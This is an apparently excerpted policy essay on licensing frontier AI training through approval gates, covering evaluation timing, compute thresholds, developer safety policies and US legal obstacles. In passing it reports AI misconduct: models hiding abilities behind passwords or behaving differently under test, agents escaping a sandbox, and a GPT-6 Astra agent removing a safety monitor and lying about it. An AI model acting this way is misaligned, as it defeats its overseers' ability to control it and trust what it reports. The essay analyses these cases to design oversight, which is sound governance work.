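Aircraft certification also depends heavily on what companies tell the regulator. Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from one requirement and covered up what it knew about unsafe systems. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA employs more than 1,400 engineers, test pilots and other experts to certify aircraft. Only about 5% of people with AI doctorates work in American government, so a new AI agency would probably depend on developers even more than the FAA depends on Boeing.

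The agency would have two advantages. Training runs are so expensive that it would have few to examine at a time. AI developers would also need new approvals much more often than Boeing does, so one that got caught lying could quickly fall behind its competitors while the agency scrutinised its next model. These advantages would help deter a developer that might be tempted to exaggerate a test result, but perhaps not one that expected its next model to put it permanently ahead.

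The most troubling admitted difficulty is unsanctioned internal use. A developer could copy a model after a supervised training run and let its engineers use it without telling the agency. Training on this scale is hard to hide because it takes so many chips, but internal use would have no customers to notice it. A developer could also show inspectors one model and run another, or train a model to hide its best abilities unless someone entered a password.

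Whistleblowers would be one defence. Volkswagen equipped 11 million cars with software that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests, and regulators found out in 2015 when an employee told them against his supervisors' orders. *Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding employees who report such cheating. But Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years by then, so inspectors should also have records of which models a company's staff are using.

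Companies can now use AI models internally without hiding it and still escape control. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but OpenAI says it covers internal models only in some cases, when the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A licensing law would have to make ordinary internal use a step that needs approval, as well as punish companies that conceal it.

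The July attack on Hugging Face suggests another change. The 2024 scheme would have developers run dangerous experiments in a sandbox, but OpenAI's agents escaped from one during tests. The agency should therefore inspect the sandbox before it authorises training, since the model may escape before the final tests.

### A training run with three gates

Suppose a company plans a training run that will use 16 units of computing over 80 days, so each unit takes five days. It measures hacking ability by giving the model 100 practice break-ins and counting how many succeed. Its last model used 1 unit and scored 10. Each doubling of computing usually adds 10 points, so the new model should score 30 after 4 units and 50 at the end. The data centre's defences can hold a model that scores up to 75.

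The regulator sets one gate before training, another on day 20 (after 4 units), and a third on day 80, before staff may use the model. At each of the first two gates, it takes the latest score and adds 20 points for the growth expected before the next gate and 20 more for surprises. The total must not exceed 75, so the latest score must be 35 or lower.

Staff will use the finished model on an office network, where the defences are good enough only for models that score 65 or lower. Better tools might raise the model's score by 10 points before the next review, so it must score 55 or lower to pass the third gate.

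| Gate | What the company measures | Pass mark | Score | Room left before the defences fail | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The last model's score | 35 | 10 | 65 points, with growth of 20 expected | The company strengthens its defences or plans a smaller run |
| Day 20 | The half-trained model's score | 35 | 32 | 43 points, with growth of 20 expected | Training stops, and the model stays offline until the defences improve |
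| Day 80 | The finished model's score with the best available tools | 55 | 52 | 13 points, with up to 10 expected from new tools | Staff can't use it; the company retrains it, keeps it in isolation or locks it away |

All three gates work if the model improves as expected. But suppose that between day 45 and day 50 it learns to work out why an attack failed and try again, and its score jumps from 44 to 84. Nobody runs the full test until day 80, so for about a month the company keeps training a model that could break out of its data centre. The third gate keeps the model off the office network, but it may already have been on the internet for weeks.

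The obvious way to catch dangerous changes sooner is to put the approval gates closer together. Companies used to space their tests by the amount of computing. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first safety policy, notes that OpenAI planned to test at least every time computing doubled. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed a fourfold increase between tests. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the shorter interval because one important ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt, had fully emerged over a fivefold increase. It warned that a dangerous change might take a threefold increase or less.

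Testing at every doubling would not help here, though. It would add a gate on day 40, when the model scores 42 and passes (42 + 10 + 20 = 72). The jump begins five days later, and computing doesn't double again until day 80. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so gates spaced this way are furthest apart when the model is most capable.

A gate every five days would catch the jump on day 50, but it would also add 11 full tests between day 20 and day 80. If training stopped for three days during each test, the run would last 33 days longer. In a data centre like the one xAI planned in Southaven, which costs about $11 million a day, the delay would cost roughly $360 million, minus whatever the chips could earn from other work. The company could avoid most of the delay by training during the tests, but the model could then improve for three more days before anyone saw the result.

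In a cheaper compromise, which *Certified Safe* calls hierarchical evaluation, the developer runs a quick automatic test very often, a longer one less often, and the full set at regular intervals. Ten practice break-ins a day would probably reveal a jump from 44 to 84. The full tests would still be necessary to assess abilities that the quick test didn't cover.

Critics of licensing worry that delays like this would let foreign developers catch up, which the scheme lists as another deep problem. If the best closed models lead the best open ones by three to eight months, a 33-day delay would use up between a seventh and a third of that lead, and the losses could add up if each new run had to wait for the last one. But an American developer can also lose its whole lead in a day if someone steals the model, so an inspection that finds a weakness in its security may be worth a month's delay.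 Stopping work 11 times to repeat the same test is much harder to justify.

### Can anyone measure a model in time?

The example assumes that the company can measure the model's ability accurately, which is getting harder. METR estimates the longest task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In spring 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A regulator could learn from such a result that the model had passed 16 hours, but not whether the true figure was 20 or 200, so it couldn't tell how close the model was to the next gate.

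Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how unfamiliar puzzles behave. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7% using the foundation's standard software. The model scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information available to the model. The 37-point gap is almost twice the 20-point margin that the invented regulator allowed for surprises. The gap might be smaller or larger on a hacking test, but a regulator that used only standard software could badly underestimate a model.

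*Certified Safe* would have developers test a model with whatever methods will be available to its users. For open weights, that includes retraining, and for internal use it includes any tool the company's engineers can build. Even a thorough test can become outdated. Existing models became more capable as soon as researchers found that they did better when asked to reason step by step. An approval should therefore require the developer to report any major new tool or further training, and to test the model again after either one.

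If a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the results can mislead the regulator even if the developer is honest. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during tests because engineers had designed them to, but a model can do so without anyone at the company intending it. Tests should therefore look as much like ordinary work as possible, and some evidence has to come from real internal use. But if the regulator relies on that evidence, it is again checking the model after it has started work.

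Developers can shorten that delay with monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff would then have another 30 minutes to show that a likely breach of a critical security boundary was a false alarm, or be expected to pause the work. In July, the company's own security alert had come eight days after the break-in. An hour would be much better, but a fast model could still copy a lot of data in that time. Monitors can also fail. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

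Outside evaluators often have little time and no right of access, as in the six-day investigation at OpenAI and the voluntary American review. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* points out that Britain's AI Security Institute can't make companies provide their models or act on dangers the institute finds. Companies now get useful tests from the institute for free. But a warning from the institute might later help someone sue a company that ignored it, so companies may become less willing to cooperate as their models get more dangerous.

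Ritchie would require testing before release and give a separate regulator the power to enforce it. The institute would share only limited information with the regulator, so that companies would still speak openly to the institute. This could preserve some trust, but the regulator might have to repeat the institute's tests. At the least, the institute should be able to tell the regulator that a model needs urgent attention.

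### Other places to put the gates

Ritchie's tests would take place after training, as a condition of release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a variant in which a developer needs a licence only for deployment, and must have trained the model safely and securely to get it. This would give developers a reason to take precautions during training but, as Smith recognises, a rule that applies only at deployment may come too late to prevent theft during training.

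If developers need approval before training, regulators must decide which models require it. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in August 2024 would take about 9 × 10²⁴ by December 2026, after 3.5 halvings. Chips also get cheaper. The proposal cites a forecast that training a model with the abilities expected at its threshold would cost about $1 million in 2028, down from more than $150 million in 2024.

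A fixed compute threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. If the agency kept lowering it, it would eventually have to license anyone with a few advanced chips. It would make more sense to require a short report for smaller training runs and the full approval process for the largest. The agency could also review a smaller model that did unexpectedly well on a dangerous task, though it would usually learn of such a model only after it had been trained.

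*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, and a data centre would need one if it could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. A data centre at that limit would take more than three years to reach the training threshold (10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds), but the low limit would help officials find a company that split a large run between several small sites. Data centres would also have to know who their customers were. Each application built on a licensed model would also need a licence.

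ControlAI would also ban certain abilities in models of any size, including escaping from a test environment and using AI to improve AI. The first ban would have made the July attack a breach of the licensing rules, but it wouldn't have made the sandbox more secure. The second would be much more disruptive. OpenAI, for example, would have to stop using GPT-6.2 Astra for much of its research.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed a series of thresholds based on a model's abilities. Developers should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one, and passing the first would depend on how well people could monitor the model. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for a similar shared limit eight days earlier, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry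 AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, so that models' abilities could grow faster than the means of monitoring them.

OpenAI would measure progress mainly by perplexity, or how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability *p* to each possible next token. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* for the tokens that come next, so perfect prediction would score 0. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model began solving open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and Pachocki expected further dramatic abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. The typical probability given to the right token is 37% at a score of 0.99, 47% at 0.76 and about 50% at 0.69.

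These figures show why small margins matter. Developers could agree to stop at 0.72, for example, just short of the range where Pachocki expects the next jump. They can also measure perplexity continuously during a training run with little extra computation, so it could provide many of the frequent checks that the three-gate example lacked.

But perplexity doesn't capture some of the most important gains in capability. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a much more dangerous system. Developers also use different test data. OpenAI's figures come from its own private code, and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Perplexity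 would be more useful as an early warning that triggers other tests than as the limit itself.

The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Until that is settled, the proposal is a prior condition that each developer would impose on itself.

### What developers require of themselves

Developers have set themselves such conditions for several years. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all the company policies it compared set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate. The companies generally planned to test models during training and before and after deployment. But *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* shows that councils, boards or other bodies within the company usually made the final decisions.

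OpenAI's treatment of Astra included both kinds of condition. The new safeguards were a prior condition for the model's limited release and for the large training run that the company had put on hold. But Astra already existed when OpenAI realised how well it might be able to hack, so the safeguards were a later condition for the training that had produced this ability.

On 28 September, OpenAI went further, saying in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given setting. Nuclear and aviation companies have long used safety cases. OpenAI called them an aspiration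 and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of ability brings new complications.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the process in more detail. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case would look for flaws in it and write a dissent, and the team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any of them could veto the training run. If staff didn't respond to an urgent alert in time, training would stop automatically. The company would keep records that nobody could alter, and auditors would have enough access to check the argument.

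The automatic stop is the best of these rules, because no manager has to decide to interrupt an expensive run. The individual veto is useful too, since one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But everyone with a veto works for the company, which can change the guidelines at any time. The guidelines resemble the administrative hold points that British nuclear companies agree to, but without the nuclear regulator's legal powers to back them up.

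By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company now trained frontier models without live internet access and its new requirements slowed releases. A regulator would want much the same reviews. It could adopt them quickly, then add outside approval and a penalty for skipping a review.

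A company can easily drop a voluntary condition. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change was that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But the exception applies when competition is close, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

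Companies sometimes slow down without a binding rule. Later in 2026, according to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the main training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI cites the cost of its own September pause as a reason for standards that would bind everyone. A licensing law could set such standards for American companies, but foreign companies would remain a problem unless other governments adopted similar rules or American officials kept control of the chips those companies needed.

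In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators could learn far more than investigators who visit briefly after an attack. An evaluator inside OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' messages and asked what staff were doing about them. But evaluators can keep refusal possible only if they have the power to stop a run or a duty to warn someone who does, because otherwise the developer still decides.

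| Measure | Prior or later condition? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation in *Certified Safe* | Prior for training | The agency |
| Requirements agreed during training in *Certified Safe* | Prior for internal use and release; later for training | The agency |
| Ritchie's mandatory tests | Prior for release; later for training | A new British regulator |
| OpenAI's thresholds | Prior for more capable models | Not settled |
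| OpenAI's safety cases | Prior for starting or continuing reinforcement learning | Any of several senior leaders at OpenAI |
| OpenAI's safeguards for Astra | Prior for release; later for the training that produced the hacking ability | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's former pledge | Prior for further development, until February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Embedded evaluators | Neither, but they can help check both | The developer, unless the evaluators have a veto |

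### Would an American court allow it?

In the United States, staged approval would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which prevent speech rather than punish it afterwards. If a court decides that publishing or running a model is a form of speech, the prior conditions that improve safety most may therefore be the hardest to defend.

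Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI models. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A federal district court accepted that his software was speech. The appeals court did not extend this to object code, which gives instructions to a machine and isn't meant for people to read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the case does not bind later courts. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which would favour a law that controls the release of models without restricting published research.

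Even if a court treated releasing a model as speech, Mark and Scher expect approval rules to survive as an administrative prior restraint, a licensing system with procedures that protect the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the US Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt access to a judge. Mark and Scher are more doubtful about secrecy rules for AI research, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

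Mark and Scher see a bigger obstacle in administrative law. Courts are unlikely to accept that existing statutes let an agency license frontier models, so Congress would have to pass a new one. The agency would then have to write detailed rules, which can take longer than a generation of models lasts. Congress could reduce this delay by putting the gates and the right to appeal in the statute and letting the agency update the tests and pass marks by a faster procedure. The statute should also state when a developer becomes entitled to approval, because otherwise a company could argue that permission to train a model included a right to use it.
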